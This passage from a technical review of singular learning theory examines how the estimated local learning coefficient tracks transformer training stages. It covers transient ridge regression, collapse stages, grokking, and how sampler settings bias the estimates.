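| 1,024 and above | 138,000 to 150,000 | falls and stays near ridge's loss | ridge |

The switch is also visible on sequences built from a training vector. At the step with the lowest loss on new vectors, models with intermediate M made predictions close to those of ridge regression even on these sequences.

The settings list a single random seed, so the table doesn't show how much these steps vary between runs with the same M. Three smaller architectures gave qualitatively similar results. The learning rate rose steadily for the first 50,000 steps, and every switch from ridge began in that period. The learning rate was therefore higher at step 14,700 than at step 2,570, which makes it hard to compare the timing across values of M.

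### Joint trajectory PCA

Carroll and colleagues compared the models without specifying the two predictors in advance, using a method they call joint trajectory PCA, which they adapted from molecular biology and neuroscience. Principal component analysis (PCA) finds the directions in which a set of data points varies most.

1. They took 512 sequences built from the first training vector, which belongs to every model's training set.
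2. At each of 2,203 checkpoints, they recorded a model's sixteen predictions for every sequence. This turns a checkpoint into a point with 8,192 coordinates.
3. They applied PCA to the points of all 24 models together, nearly 53,000 in total, and drew each model's path along the first two components.
4. They then placed ridge and the dMMSE predictors on the same map, using their predictions for the same sequences.

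The first component follows the loss on these sequences, so it mostly shows how far training has progressed. The second corresponds to the difference between dMMSE and ridge, although the analysis used neither predictor. It depends mainly on the third to fifth predictions in a sequence, when the model has seen only two to four examples and the two predictors still give different answers. On the map, models with small M go straight to dMMSE. As M increases, their paths bend further towards ridge before reaching dMMSE, and beyond the threshold they go to ridge and stay there.

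The map's two principal components capture only 27.5 per cent of the variance in the predictions. PCA also produces smooth curves with turning points from random drift, so the bend towards ridge could be an artefact. Carroll and colleagues treat the bend as real because the turning points coincide with the lowest loss on new vectors. When they used only evenly spaced checkpoints, without the extra ones early in training, the paths looked rather different.

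The map is a second way to find a change that doesn't need a progress measure. It uses only the model's outputs, while the LLC depends on the weights around a checkpoint, so the map can serve as a check on the LLC.

### The estimated LLC of each solution

A formula has no LLC, because the LLC depends on the architecture that implements it. Carroll and colleagues therefore estimated it for their fully trained models. They took the estimate for the model with unlimited vectors as the LLC of ridge, and the estimates for models with small M as the LLCs of the corresponding dMMSE solutions. Their argument depends on the order of these estimates rather than their size:

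- At very small M, the memorizing solution has a lower estimated LLC than ridge.
- The estimate for the memorizing solution grows with M, and passes the estimate for ridge at about the values of M where transience begins.
- Above M = 32, it stops growing.

Carroll and colleagues did not expect the last result, because going from 64 vectors to 128 gives the model another 512 numbers to store, which should require more precise weights. They suggest that these models may not have fully learned dMMSE.

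The sampler ran eight chains of 4,000 steps for each estimate and discarded the first 2,500 steps of each. Its effective inverse temperature was 30 and its localization strength only 0.01, far below the values Hoogland and colleagues had used. With so weak a pull toward the checkpoint, the samples stay near it more because the chains are short than because of the pull. Over a whole chain, the noise alone moves a weight by about 0.45 (one standard deviation), whereas the target distribution has a standard deviation of 10 in a completely flat direction.

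Carroll and colleagues tested convergence on 25 checkpoints. In 22 of them, the average loss early in the retained samples was within 2 per cent of the average late in them. The exceptions were mostly the final checkpoints of models with small M, which represent the memorizing solution. A stricter statistical test indicated that most chains were far from converged, but the researchers disregarded it because it is sensitive to trends too small to matter. The comparison is therefore least reliable for the memorizing solution, though an error of a few per cent would reverse the order of the two estimates only if they were close.

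### What the LLC curve shows of the switch

Carroll and colleagues also estimated the LLC throughout training. The curves rise and fall gradually, with brief plateaus in between. Except at very small M, every model has an early plateau, which may correspond to a simple prediction that ignores the examples. All the curves also decline late in training. Hoogland and colleagues had seen similar declines in their regression model, together with a collapse of many weights.

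For some of the smaller intermediate values of M, the estimated LLC rises sharply around the step with the lowest loss on new vectors, as expected if the model is moving from a simple general solution to a complex memorizing one. At larger intermediate values, the rise is weaker or absent, although the models still move away from ridge regression. Their final LLC estimates are higher than that of the model trained on unlimited vectors, but the curves don't clearly show when the change happened.

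In these runs, the model's predictions show that it changed its solution, but for some values of M the LLC curve does not mark the change. Carroll and colleagues point out that at these values the switch happens close to or during the LLC's general decline, which could hide a rise. The LLC could miss a stage in a language model in the same way, and nobody has formulas for language models that would reveal it.

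### The explanation by a changing tradeoff

Carroll and colleagues explain transient ridge with the free energy formula, which weighs a solution's loss against its LLC and gives the loss more importance as data accumulate. The argument has four premises, with different kinds of support:

1. On the training sequences, dMMSE has a lower loss than ridge, and the gap shrinks as M grows. Theory establishes that dMMSE is at least as good, and the researchers confirmed the shrinking gap by evaluating both formulas.
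2. Beyond a certain M, the memorizing solution has a higher LLC than ridge. The evidence is the estimates from fully trained models.
3. The remaining terms of the free energy are about equal for the two solutions. This is a simplifying assumption.
4. Training favours solutions in roughly the same order as a Bayesian posterior does, with training time in place of the number of samples. This is an analogy that nobody has derived.

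If all four hold, three cases follow. At small M, the memorizing solution is simpler and more accurate, so training should go straight to it. At intermediate M, it is more accurate but more complex, so training should reach the ridge solution first. At large M, the gap in loss is so small that the switch would need more training than the model receives. The switch should come later as M grows. For a fixed difference in LLC, halving the gap in loss doubles the value of n/log n at which the preferred solution changes.

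The three cases match the observed pattern, and the turning points do come later as M increases up to 128, but not at a steady rate. The turning point moves only from step 2,570 to step 3,300 between M = 16 and M = 46, then jumps to step 9,200 at M = 64. The estimated LLC of the memorizing solution is flat in this range, so only the shrinking gap in loss could cause a delay, and that doesn't obviously explain the jump.

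A more serious problem is that the LLC estimates come from models at the end of training. A model about to leave ridge at step 3,000 has not yet gone through the late decline in LLC, but the model used to estimate the LLC of ridge has, as have the models used for dMMSE. The order of the two solutions' LLCs might have been different at step 3,000. Carroll and colleagues acknowledge that the solutions at the end of training may not be the ones that influenced its course, and that they have no obvious way to obtain an intermediate one.

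The explanation is also meant for switches that raise the LLC. Explaining a transition like grokking, from a memorizing solution to a simpler one with the same loss, requires the terms that premise 3 ignores.

### Why large models of the task never memorize

Taken literally, the free energy formula predicts that every model with a finite M will eventually move from ridge to dMMSE, because dMMSE always has lower loss. The models with M of 362 or more showed no sign of this. Carroll and colleagues consider several explanations but do not settle on one.

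The network may be unable to implement dMMSE well enough to beat ridge when M is large. The smaller architectures had slightly lower thresholds, as this explanation would suggest. The network has to compare every stored vector with the examples, which may be harder than storing the vectors. Storage alone is unlikely to be the limit, since 256 vectors with eight components are 2,048 numbers and the model has 2.65 million weights.

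Training may also have been too short, although the models near the threshold reached their lowest loss on new vectors around step 30,000, which was 120,000 steps before training ended. Another possibility is that the network loses its ability to change. At roughly the threshold, the switch would have to happen during the late decline in LLC, when many weights may be collapsing. Finally, training may not follow the Bayesian pattern here.

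Experiments with Markov chains give some evidence of a limit on what the network can represent. In *Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers* (2026), Gibson, Cui and Reddy trained two-layer transformers on sequences from K fixed chains, each with ten states. The general solution uses an induction head to estimate how often one state follows another in the current sequence. The memorizing solution identifies which of the K chains produced the sequence and recalls that chain's transition probabilities.

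Gibson and colleagues found two thresholds for K. Below the lower one, the network memorizes before the induction head can form. Between the two, the general solution appears and later gives way to memorization. Its duration grows roughly as 1/(K₂ − K)², where K₂ is the upper threshold, so halving the distance to K₂ makes it last about four times as long. The researchers infer that the general solution lasts forever above K₂, where the network could not reliably encode and retrieve any of the chains.

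A similar law in regression would favour the limited-capacity explanation. Under the free energy formula, the wait should stay finite at every M, as long as the network can implement dMMSE. To distinguish the two, a researcher would have to continue runs with M between about 128 and 500 for much longer than 150,000 steps and check whether the wait grows without bound as M approaches a particular value.

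### A race between separate circuits

The tradeoff explanation compares two finished solutions. Other researchers study how fast the circuit for each one forms. Nguyen and Reddy (2024), in *Differential learning kinetics govern the transition from memorization to generalization*, trained a one-layer transformer to give the label of an item, either +1 or −1. The item always appears with its label among 100 earlier item-label pairs, so the model can copy the label from there. It can also memorize the labels of all K items in the training data.

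In their theory, the attention head does the copying and the MLP does the memorizing. Each produces a score, and the model adds the two. The circuits interact only through the loss. Once one predicts the labels well, the other has little left to learn from. The general solution appears if the attention head learns to copy before the MLP has memorized the data. In separate experiments on MLPs alone, the memorizing time grew as K to the power 0.7, where K is the number of items, so doubling K lengthens it by a factor of about 1.6. From this, the theory predicts that the threshold in K grows with the number of pairs in the input to the power 1.43, which is close to the measured power of 1.41.

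In their model, a penalty on large weights makes the general solution fade. After the head has learned to copy, the loss is approximately

c · e^(−w) + λw²/2,

where w is the strength of the copying, λ is the size of the penalty, and c falls as the MLP slowly memorizes the labels. The best w satisfies w · e^w = c/λ. If c/λ is 1,000, w is about 5.2. When memorization has brought c/λ down to 1, w is 0.57, and at 0.01 it is almost zero. Without the penalty, w never shrinks and the model keeps the general solution. In the transformer itself, transience appeared only when Nguyen and Reddy penalized the attention weights more heavily than those of the MLP.

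This cannot be why the regression models leave ridge, because Carroll and colleagues trained them without weight decay or any other explicit penalty. Copying gives the right label every time, so memorizing cannot improve accuracy, and only a penalty can push the copying circuit out. Ridge, however, always leaves some loss that dMMSE would remove, so training can favor dMMSE without a penalty. A race could still explain why ridge comes first.

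Chan, Chen and colleagues (2024) give a related account, also for the labelling of items. As Carroll and colleagues summarize it, learning from the input is at first more accurate than memorization for rare classes. As the model sees more examples of a class, memorization becomes the more accurate of the two, because the model's induction mechanism has limited precision. As in the tradeoff explanation, the switch is due to accuracy, but here its timing depends on how much data the model has seen for each class.

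### Circuits that help each other

Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues found in *Strategy Coopetition Explains the Emergence and Transience of In-Context Learning* (2025) that the general solution and its replacement can share parts. They trained two-layer attention-only transformers on images of handwritten characters from 12,800 classes. Each input has two labeled images followed by a third image from one of the same two classes. Each class always has the same label.

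At first, the model finds the matching image in the input and copies its label. After much longer training, it uses the label it has memorized for the class, but only to choose between the two labels in the input. If the right label is not one of the two, the model does little better than chance.

Singh and colleagues combined weights from different checkpoints to see what changes during the switch. When they put the final second layer into earlier versions of the network, the behaviour at each step after an initial flat stretch stayed nearly the same, so the second layer hardly changes during the switch. In the first layer, heads that had attended to the previous token begin to attend to their own position instead.

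They then tested whether the eventual solution helps the general one form. A network trained on data where only copying from the input helps got stuck for a long time. It learned quickly when they gave it the finished second layer from the original run and kept that layer fixed. Second layers from a network that had never learned the general solution also worked if taken between roughly 10 and 32 million sequences into its training. Later ones didn't, apparently because they were too specialized.

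Singh and colleagues conclude that the general solution appears because it lowers the loss, lies close to the path towards the final solution, and forms faster than the final one. They built these conditions into a small mathematical model with four vectors. Vectors a, b and c implement the general solution, and d, b and c implement the final one. Because both solutions use b and c, learning one helps with learning the other, while an added term penalizes large values of a and d occurring together. The general solution forms first because a has only 20 components and d has 160. The final solution then replaces it, as long as the general solution has a small extra loss.

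When Singh and colleagues removed that extra loss, the general solution stayed. This suggested changing the real task so that one of the two images in the input is identical to the third, rather than another drawing of the same character. The change makes matching easier and removes the advantage of memorizing, and the transformer kept the general solution. They also ruled out two simpler explanations. The final solution appeared at about the same time when they blocked the general one, so it does not need the general one to form first. Disabling the three first-layer heads that normally support the general solution only slightly delayed that solution, so it does not depend on a lucky initialization of those heads.

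### Observations that would separate the accounts

The experiment with identical images does not distinguish between the accounts as well as it might seem to, because the free energy formula also predicts no switch to a more complex solution if the general solution has no disadvantage in loss. A better test would change the speed of learning without changing either solution, for example by lowering the learning rate of only the MLPs in the regression models. If MLPs do the memorizing, the race account predicts that ridge would last longer and appear at smaller M. The tradeoff account gives no reason for such a shift, since the loss and the LLC of both solutions would stay the same.

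*Fisher information and the geometry of memorization in neural networks* (Bernstein, Goddard and colleagues, 2026) already provides evidence on where regression models memorize. The researchers trained three-layer transformers on a noise-free version of the task until the models overfitted to the training vectors. For each part of the network, they then kept only the components of the weights along the directions to which the outputs were most sensitive, as measured by the Fisher information matrix. Doing this in the middle layer's MLP made predictions much better for new vectors and worse for the training vectors, and recovered about half of the performance lost since the best point in training. Doing it in the same layer's attention part only made performance worse.

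The general solution had therefore not disappeared from the weights. This fits a model with two circuits whose outputs add up better than it fits a move from one isolated solution to another, although the free energy formula allows the two regions to have something in common. It also suggests another reason why the estimated LLC stops growing above M = 32. If the memorized vectors occupy directions that barely affect the outputs, they may have little effect on estimates from short sampling chains. Neither study tested this explanation.

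For regression, the evidence counts against the strongest form of cooperation. The model with unlimited vectors had nothing to memorize, yet it learned ridge. In the Markov-chain experiments of Gibson and colleagues, the general solution appeared at a time that did not depend on K once K was above the lower threshold. The solutions may still share a layer, since both of the two-state solutions in those experiments need a first layer that attends to the previous state. Singh and colleagues found the opposite, with the second layer staying the same and the first changing. A transplant like the one Singh and colleagues used could test for sharing in regression, by taking a layer from a model that has learned dMMSE, keeping it fixed in a new network, and checking whether that network learns ridge faster from unlimited vectors.

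Training on vectors with unequal frequencies would test the account of Chan and colleagues. The model should memorize the common vectors first and keep using ridge for the rare ones, whereas in the simplest version of the tradeoff the whole model switches at once.

Testing the tradeoff explanation requires LLC estimates from the weights that a model passes through during training. If the explanation is correct, the estimated LLC within a run should be lower while the model is close to ridge than after it has moved to dMMSE, at every M where the switch occurs. The existing curves show this only for some of the smaller values of M. A fair test at larger values would first have to prevent the late decline or move the switch away from it, for example by changing the learning-rate schedule.

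## Stages in which estimated complexity falls

The late decline in the LLC that obscures the switch from ridge to dMMSE also occurs elsewhere. Carroll and colleagues call periods of decline "collapse" stages, because some weights in the smaller regression model shrink towards zero during them. Three of the ten stages that Hoogland and colleagues found in their two main runs show a net fall in the estimated LLC.

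| Stage | Steps | Fall in estimated LLC | Equivalent in units of loss | Fall in test loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LM3 | 6,500 to 8,500 | 1.57 | 0.07 nats | 0.18 nats |
| LR3 | 40,000 to 126,000 | 12.3 | 0.18 | 0.07 |
| LR4 | 126,000 to 320,000 | 44.1 | 0.66 | 0.05 |

The fourth column divides the fall by nβ, which converts it back into a loss (a squared error for the regression model). LR3 and LR4 together reverse a third of the earlier rise in the regression model's estimated complexity. LM3 reverses about 3 per cent of the earlier rise for the language model, so the falls in the two models may not be the same phenomenon.

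### The language models

Nobody has established what causes the fall in LM3. The suggestion that it comes from interaction between heads fits the timing, since previous-token heads form during this stage and soon feed the induction heads.

The one-layer language model makes this explanation less likely, at least if the interaction is between layers. Its estimated LLC falls between steps 400 and 900, even though its heads have no second layer to interact with. Hoogland and colleagues did not investigate this drop closely, but they noticed that in both models the estimated LLC falls before a visible bump in the loss. Averaging the loss over whole stages would hide this bump. Both models then begin to make more use of context, as the one-layer model starts to use position and longer sequences and the two-layer model forms its induction heads.

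Two cases are not enough to establish a pattern, and there is a counterexample. The two-layer model also starts to use position at step 900, but its LLC curve only levels off there before rising again. Both language models were trained with weight decay, which could also explain the falls by removing weights the models no longer needed. A run without weight decay would show whether the falls remain. Estimating an LLC for each head, as in *Differentiation and Specialization of Attention Heads via the Refined Local Learning Coefficient*, could show which heads contribute to the fall in LM3.

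### Transformers that sort lists

A simpler task makes it easier to see what changes inside a model while its LLC falls. In these experiments, a one-layer attention-only transformer receives ten different numbers between 0 and 50, then a separator, and has to output the numbers in sorted order. The residual stream has 96 dimensions and each head has 48. Training uses layer normalization and weight decay.

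A one-head model reaches full accuracy on the task at around step 100, and its estimated LLC falls from around step 1,000 with no change in accuracy. In a two-head model, the estimated LLC also begins to fall around step 1,000, and the heads specialize as it falls. At the LLC's peak, both heads copy numbers from the whole range. Afterwards, each head copies only numbers from certain contiguous blocks, which alternate between the two heads. Because each head then handles fewer numbers, the model as a whole may need less precise weights.

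Several variations test this interpretation:

| Variation on the two-head model | Estimated LLC | Heads |
|---|---|---|
| No layer normalization | peaks at step 27,000, then falls until step 60,000 | specialize; accuracy about 90 per cent |
| No weight decay | falls | specialize less clearly |
| Neither | peaks just before step 400, then falls slowly until step 10,000 | specialize weakly; full accuracy |
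| Some neighbouring numbers swapped in the sorted lists used for training | does not fall | do not divide the numbers between them |

The fall therefore doesn't depend on layer normalization or explicit weight decay. Its absence in the last row supports a link with specialization, but other results weaken the case for one. The LLC also falls, though less strongly, in the one-head model, where the work can't be divided between heads. Across the variations, the size of the fall does not track the degree of specialization. With the swapped numbers, the heads reorganize late in training into roles that partly cancel each other, but this change does not appear in the LLC curve. The LLC also doesn't fall in every small algorithmic model. In a transformer that learns cumulative sums, it rises and levels off as accuracy reaches 100 per cent.

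### What collapses in the regression model

The regression model's estimated LLC falls after the model has learned to use the examples in its input. During LR3 and LR4, the model keeps improving on typical sequences but gets worse on unusually large inputs. Several parts of the network also lose much of their variety during these stages, and Hoogland and colleagues suggest why each loss might lower the LLC.

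**Layer normalization and unembedding.** The last layer normalization rescales the residual stream's 64 entries, and the unembedding takes a weighted sum of them to give the prediction. In LR3 and LR4, many of the normalization and unembedding weights go to zero together, and the prediction comes to depend on only a handful of entries. When an entry's normalization weight is zero, its unembedding weight multiplies only the bias, so doubling one and halving the other leaves the prediction unchanged. If the bias is also zero, the unembedding weight can take any value without affecting the prediction.

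In LR4 the collapse spreads to earlier layers, most clearly to the normalization before the first attention layer. It eventually affects every layer normalization except the one before the second MLP. In some of the intermediate ones, the weights shrink but don't get as close to zero.

**Embeddings.** Each input x enters the network as four numbers and each output y as one, in a separate slot, so the embedding maps five dimensions into the 64 of the stream. Late in LR2, one of these five begins to disappear, and the embedding starts to map y into the same four-dimensional space as x. The weakest direction then explains only 2.9 per cent of the variance just after the embedding, while each of the others explains about 24 per cent. The size of this change is uncertain, because a caption in the paper gives about 3 per cent for the start of LR2 and half that for the end of training, which would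 mean the direction was already weak before the collapse began.

The vectors that encode position also lose dimensions and move closer to the space used by the embedding. The paper dates this to late LR2 and LR3, but an online summary of it, *stagewise development in neural networks*, places it in LR4.

Some attention heads come to attend almost entirely to one position, and to the same relative position whatever the numbers are. These include heads that always attend to the previous token, the previous x or the previous y. Hoogland and colleagues argue that if no position ever attends to a certain token, the part of the head's computation that handles this token becomes irrelevant. This could apply to the previous-x and previous-y heads, which consistently skip tokens, but not to heads that attend to the previous token or to their own position, since every token then receives attention.

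Even for the heads that skip tokens, the published derivation has a gap. It treats the skipped token as a column of the output weight matrix, but the columns correspond to components of the head's values, which all tokens share, so skipping one token frees no column. A head that ignored every x could still free some weights, because its value weights would then have to handle only the y tokens. Fixed attention might also lower the estimate more simply, because small changes to the query and key weights matter less once a head puts nearly all its attention on one token. A change in the scores that moves an attention weight from 50 to 60 per cent moves one of 99 per cent only to 99.3.

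### The rank argument

For the embedding, the reasoning can be made quantitative. Suppose one linear map feeds another, and the first loses a dimension of its output, so its rank falls by one. The second map then receives no input along the lost direction. If the second map has 64 outputs, the 64 weights that multiply only that direction can now take any value. Each unused weight lowers the LLC by 1/2, so the LLC falls by 64/2 = 32. In general, a drop in rank from r to r′ before a map with m outputs lowers the LLC by m(r − r′)/2.

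Chun (2026), in *The Geometric Cost of Normalization*, proves the same formula for a single linear layer with squared loss whose inputs lie in a smaller subspace. Chun mainly applies it to layer normalization, which subtracts the mean from a vector so that its entries add up to zero. This removes one dimension before training begins. The reduction is constant, so it cannot explain a fall during training, but it can be used to test the formula. With five inputs and four outputs, the LLC should drop from 10 to 8 when the inputs lie on a flat surface through the origin. The estimates were 12.0 and 9.9, both about 2 too high, but their difference of 2.1 is close to the predicted 2.

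With ten outputs, the predicted drop was 5, but the median estimate was 3.7 with a standard deviation of 2.1, and the runs clustered around two different values. Chun attributes this to the sampler. The regression model contains many such maps, each with 64 outputs.

### Why 32 cannot be compared with 44.1

It is tempting to read 32 as most of the fall of 44.1 in LR4. The two numbers are not comparable, for several reasons.

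The 32 is a change in the theoretical LLC, while the 44.1 is a change in an estimate made with one choice of nβ and γ. A direction adds a full 1/2 to the estimate only if the loss is steep along it.

The count also depends on which maps one includes. In the first attention layer, three maps with 64 outputs each compute the queries, keys and values. Applying the argument to all three gives 96, more than the combined fall of 56.4 in LR3 and LR4. The timing doesn't match either, because the embedding begins to lose its dimension late in LR2, while the estimate is still rising, although the rise slows at about that point.

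Another problem is that the argument holds the first map fixed, while the LLC of the whole network allows every weight to vary. In the simplest case, each map has one weight and the output is b·a·x. If a is zero, b can change without affecting the output. But before a became zero, raising a and lowering b in proportion also left the output unchanged. The LLC is 1/2 in both cases, as long as b is not zero.

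The same cancellation happens at full size. For a linear embedding from five dimensions to 64, followed by an invertible linear map from 64 to 64, the LLC of the pair is 160 whether the embedding has rank five or four. When the embedding loses a rank, 64 weights in the second map can vary without changing the output, but the second map can no longer compensate for 64 of the possible changes to the embedding. The real network has nonlinear parts, so the cancellation may not be exact there, but the linear case shows that 32 is not a safe prediction even in theory.

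### How far the mechanisms explain the fall

Hoogland and colleagues present these mechanisms as suggestive and list several obstacles to a stronger claim. The theory requires weights that are exactly zero in the limit of infinite data, but the measured weights are only small. There must be some threshold below which a weight is effectively zero, but its value is unknown. The embedding's rank does not drop exactly, and a layer normalization stands between the embedding and the next linear map, so the simple count for two successive maps doesn't apply. Even if every mechanism works as described, it is unknown how much of the 56.4 they explain, and there may be other causes.

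The cause of the collapse is also unclear. The regression model was trained without weight decay or dropout (a technique that randomly disables parts of a network during training), so no explicit pressure pushed its weights towards zero. Hoogland and colleagues regard this as a clear case of implicit regularization, a preference for simpler solutions that comes from the optimizer or the architecture. One possible cause is the learning rate, which rose steadily until step 250,000 and then declined. All of LR3 and nearly two thirds of LR4 fall in the rising part, and the rate is declining by LR5, when the estimated LLC has stopped falling. Repeating the run with a constant learning rate would show whether the large weight updates matter.

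### A simpler model or a less sensitive estimate

A fall in the estimate could mean that the theoretical LLC has fallen. It could also mean that the sampler, which works at a coarse scale, is no longer sensitive to directions that still matter in theory. When weights shrink without reaching zero, the estimate can fall even if the theoretical LLC does not.

The product of two weights, such as a normalization weight and an unembedding weight, illustrates the difference. Suppose the loss is (ab − 1)² and the checkpoint is at a = b = 1. With nβ and γ both at 66.7, as the second version of the paper implies for the regression model, perfect sampling would give an estimate of about 0.40. If the loss is instead (ab)² and both weights are zero, the estimate is about 0.013, roughly 97 per cent lower, although the theoretical LLC is 1/2 in both cases. With the third version's weaker pull towards the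 checkpoint, a γ of 13.3, the two estimates would be about 0.48 and 0.13, a drop of nearly three quarters. The estimate is lower when both weights are zero because perturbing either weight alone doesn't change the loss, and the pull keeps both perturbations small.

Chun found a related effect by putting a small bump on the flat surface that held the inputs. Any bump, however slight, gives the inputs back their fifth dimension and should restore the full 2 points of LLC. In practice the estimate depended on how many inputs landed on it:

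| Height of the bump | Rise in estimate, wide bump | Rise in estimate, narrow bump |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.04 | 0.001 |
| 0.5 | 0.60 | 0.03 |
| 1 | 1.32 | 0.10 |
| 2 | 1.77 | 0.33 |

By the same logic, the estimate for a transformer could fall gradually as a dimension fades, while the theoretical LLC stayed constant until the dimension was completely gone.

This does not make the fall an artefact, because a model whose output barely responds to many of its weights is simpler in practice, whatever the limit of infinite precision would show. Curvature measurements also rule out the trivial explanation that the whole loss landscape became flatter. From about step 120,000, the trace and the largest eigenvalue of the regression model's Hessian increased, while the estimated LLC kept falling throughout LR4. Those two statistics mostly reflect the steepest directions, so a few directions probably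 became steeper while many others flattened. This fits a model that reads its prediction from fewer entries of the residual stream.

As a direct check, a researcher could set the collapsed weights to exactly zero and see whether the loss changes, then replace the supposedly free weights with random values and measure the loss again. Repeating the LLC estimates on the edited model would show how much of the fall is due to these weights. If the fall shrank as nβ increased, that would suggest that the loss depends weakly on some directions in weight space, rather than not at all.

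### Why the costlier solution comes first

Even if the fall in the LLC is real, the theories behind the plateau rule do not predict it, because saddle-to-saddle learning and the posterior's crossover between two solutions both lead to more complex solutions.

The free energy formula can also favour a simpler solution. If two solutions have the same loss and LLCs of 60 and 40, the simpler one has the lower free energy by 20 · log n, which is 138 for a thousand samples. But with equal constants, the posterior would favour the simpler solution at every sample size, so it would never have concentrated around the other one. The regression model is even harder to explain, because its loss fell along with its LLC in both stages. On those figures, the later weights are better in both respects, and a Bayesian learner should have gone to them directly.

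Hoogland and colleagues suspect that the explanation lies in one of the differences between Bayesian inference and gradient training, but leave a full account as an open problem. The most obvious difference is that gradient training changes the weights in small steps. It may first reach a solution that is more complex than necessary, because that solution is close to the random starting point or because many different sets of weights lead to it, and simplify it later. The free energy formula compares solutions without accounting for the path training takes to reach them.

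Other measures of complexity have also risen and then fallen during training. Hoogland and colleagues cite Angelica Chen and colleagues (2024), who found that two such measures spiked when a language model acquired attention heads that follow syntax.

### Falling LLC in grokking

Grokking is the natural place to study a fall in estimated complexity, because a network that groks fits its training data long before it generalizes. Its solutions before and after generalizing both have almost zero training loss, but the LLC can distinguish them. Two recent studies use addition modulo a prime p, where the network is trained on some of the p² possible sums and must predict the rest.

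Cullen, Estan-Ruiz and colleagues (2026), in *A Basin-Selection Perspective on Grokking via Singular Learning Theory*, derive exact LLCs for a two-layer network that squares the output of each hidden unit. Each of the two input numbers is encoded as a list of p entries with a single 1, so a unit has 2p input weights and p output weights. Multiplying a unit's input weights by a factor c and dividing its output weights by c² doesn't change the network's output, which leaves 3p − 1 directions per unit that do. Under certain conditions, the LLC of a solution with K distinct units is therefore K(3p − 1)/2, until K is so large that extra units add nothing new. For p = 7, each unit contributes 10, so a solution with 30 distinct units has an LLC of 300 and one with 12 has an LLC of 120.

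On this basis, Cullen and colleagues describe grokking as a move from a memorizing solution with a higher LLC to a generalizing one with a lower LLC. They distinguish which solution a posterior would prefer, which singular learning theory addresses, from when or whether training reaches it, which depends on the optimizer's behaviour. The stage studies tend to conflate these two questions. Cullen and colleagues do not treat training time as a stand-in for the number of samples, which is fixed in grokking. They also report that LLC curves estimated from the training data track the onset of generalization.

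This treats the puzzle more clearly than the transformer studies do, but it doesn't explain when the switch happens, which still has to be found by experiment. It also doesn't apply directly to LR3 and LR4, because the regression model of Hoogland and colleagues received new sequences at every step and so had no fixed training set to memorize and then abandon.

An attempt to predict the timing of transitions had little success. In *Using physics-inspired Singular Learning Theory to understand grokking & other phase transitions*, Lakkapragada (2025) tested whether the time a network takes to grok depends exponentially on the change in its free energy. The idea came from a law in chemistry, in which the rate of a reaction depends exponentially on an energy. Of 500 small networks trained on 40 per cent of the sums modulo 53, 168 grokked. Among these, the logarithm of the delay was only weakly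 related to the change in free energy. The direction of the relationship is hard to interpret, because the formula as printed implies a positive slope, but Lakkapragada counts the observed negative slope as support. In a second test, with 60 small autoencoders, the slope was positive or negative depending on how the transitions were identified.

Lakkapragada also mentions an unpublished comparison on a different task, fitting a sine function, in which a wide network that memorized had a lower LLC than a compact model that generalized. This does not contradict the account of Cullen and colleagues, because they compare solutions within one network and these two models had different architectures. But it shows that a low LLC alone does not indicate generalization.

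If the LLC started to fall before accuracy on unseen sums rose, it could serve as an early warning of grokking. Lakkapragada estimated the LLC only before and after grokking, so those estimates cannot show which change came first. According to *Understanding AI from the Inside*, nobody has yet used the LLC to predict a transition before it happened.

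## How far the stages depend on the estimator and the cutting rule

To divide a training run into stages, a researcher estimates the LLC at each checkpoint by sampling, then applies a rule that smooths the estimates and identifies plateaus. The researcher has to choose settings for both steps. The estimates can be badly wrong and still give the right stages, depending on the kind of error.

### Errors that move a boundary

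Suppose the true LLC at five successive checkpoints is 10, 20, 21, 30 and 26. The curve is nearly flat between the second and third checkpoints and peaks at the fourth.

| Error | Estimates | Effect on the boundaries |
|---|---|---|
| Every value doubled | 20, 40, 42, 60, 52 | none |
| Right order, wrong distances | 10, 15, 22, 30, 26 | the pause disappears, the peak stays |
| Two neighbours in the wrong order | 10, 21, 20, 30, 26 | the pause becomes a peak and a trough |

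An error that scales the estimate by the same factor at every checkpoint doesn't affect the stages, provided the tolerance for near-zero slopes is rescaled by that factor. Ranking neighbouring checkpoints in the wrong order creates or removes peaks and troughs. Locating a plateau requires accurate differences between checkpoints as well as the right order. Errors that change during training are the most damaging because they add their own slope to the curve. Most tests of the estimator have checked values or rankings, which provide little evidence about whether it locates plateaus correctly.

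### Divergence and chains that stop too early

A single direction in which the loss is hw²/2, with curvature h, shows how the sampler's settings can cause trouble. Apart from the noise, each SGLD step multiplies the distance from the checkpoint by 1 − a, where

a = η(nβh + γ)/2.

If a is greater than 2, each step overshoots the checkpoint and ends farther from it than it began, so the chain diverges. With the published settings, this happens at a curvature of about 180 for the language model and 200 for the regression model.

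The estimate becomes inaccurate well before the chain diverges. The discrete steps make the variance of the samples too large by a factor of 1/(1 − a/2), so a direction with half the critical curvature contributes twice as much as it should. This inflation is harder to notice than a diverging chain, and it grows as the curvature increases. It cannot explain the fall in LR4, because the regression model's largest curvature increased during most of that stage, which would have pushed the estimate up.

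A chain that stops too early usually gives too low an estimate, because it starts at the checkpoint, where the excess loss is zero. Flat directions take longest to settle, since only the pull toward the checkpoint limits how far the samples spread. At the language model's settings, the variance in a flat direction reaches 99 per cent of its final value within the first 50 of the 200 steps. For the regression model, it reaches 98 per cent during the 1,000 discarded steps. The chains are therefore long enough for this simple landscape, but in a real network, good settings of the weights can form long curved valleys, which take longer to explore.

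The running estimates that Hoogland and colleagues plot for each chain show divergence clearly but are less sensitive to slow drift. After 200 samples, each new sample moves the average only about 1/200 of the way toward its own value, so the line flattens partly because of the averaging. Comparing the raw losses early and late in the retained samples, as Carroll and colleagues did, is a stricter test for drift.

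### Checkpoints that are not at a minimum

In the third failure, the chain moves to weights with a lower loss than the checkpoint's. This is a particular risk in the middle of training, when the loss still slopes downhill and the chain tends to follow the slope.

The size of the effect is easy to calculate for a straight slope with gradient g. The weights drift downhill until the pull balances the gradient, at a distance of nβg/γ. The loss there is lower by nβg²/γ, and multiplying by nβ gives the error in the estimate:

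error = −(nβg)²/γ.

With the language model's settings, a gradient of length 0.58 would lower the estimate by 1.57, the whole net fall in LM3. For the regression model, gradients of length 0.19 and 0.36 would produce the falls in LR3 and LR4. These figures assume that the gradient lies entirely along directions without curvature. In steeply curved directions, the chain soon reaches the bottom of the slope, so the error is much smaller.

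Hoogland and colleagues rely on the estimates being stable under strong localization. This stability rules out a chain that runs away, but the estimate can still be biased, because on a straight slope the chain also settles, at a point with lower loss than the checkpoint. A constant bias would not affect the stages, but the gradient changes during training, and the bias changes with it. If the gradient shrank over some period, the estimate would rise even if the degeneracy stayed the same, and if the gradient grew, the estimate would fall.

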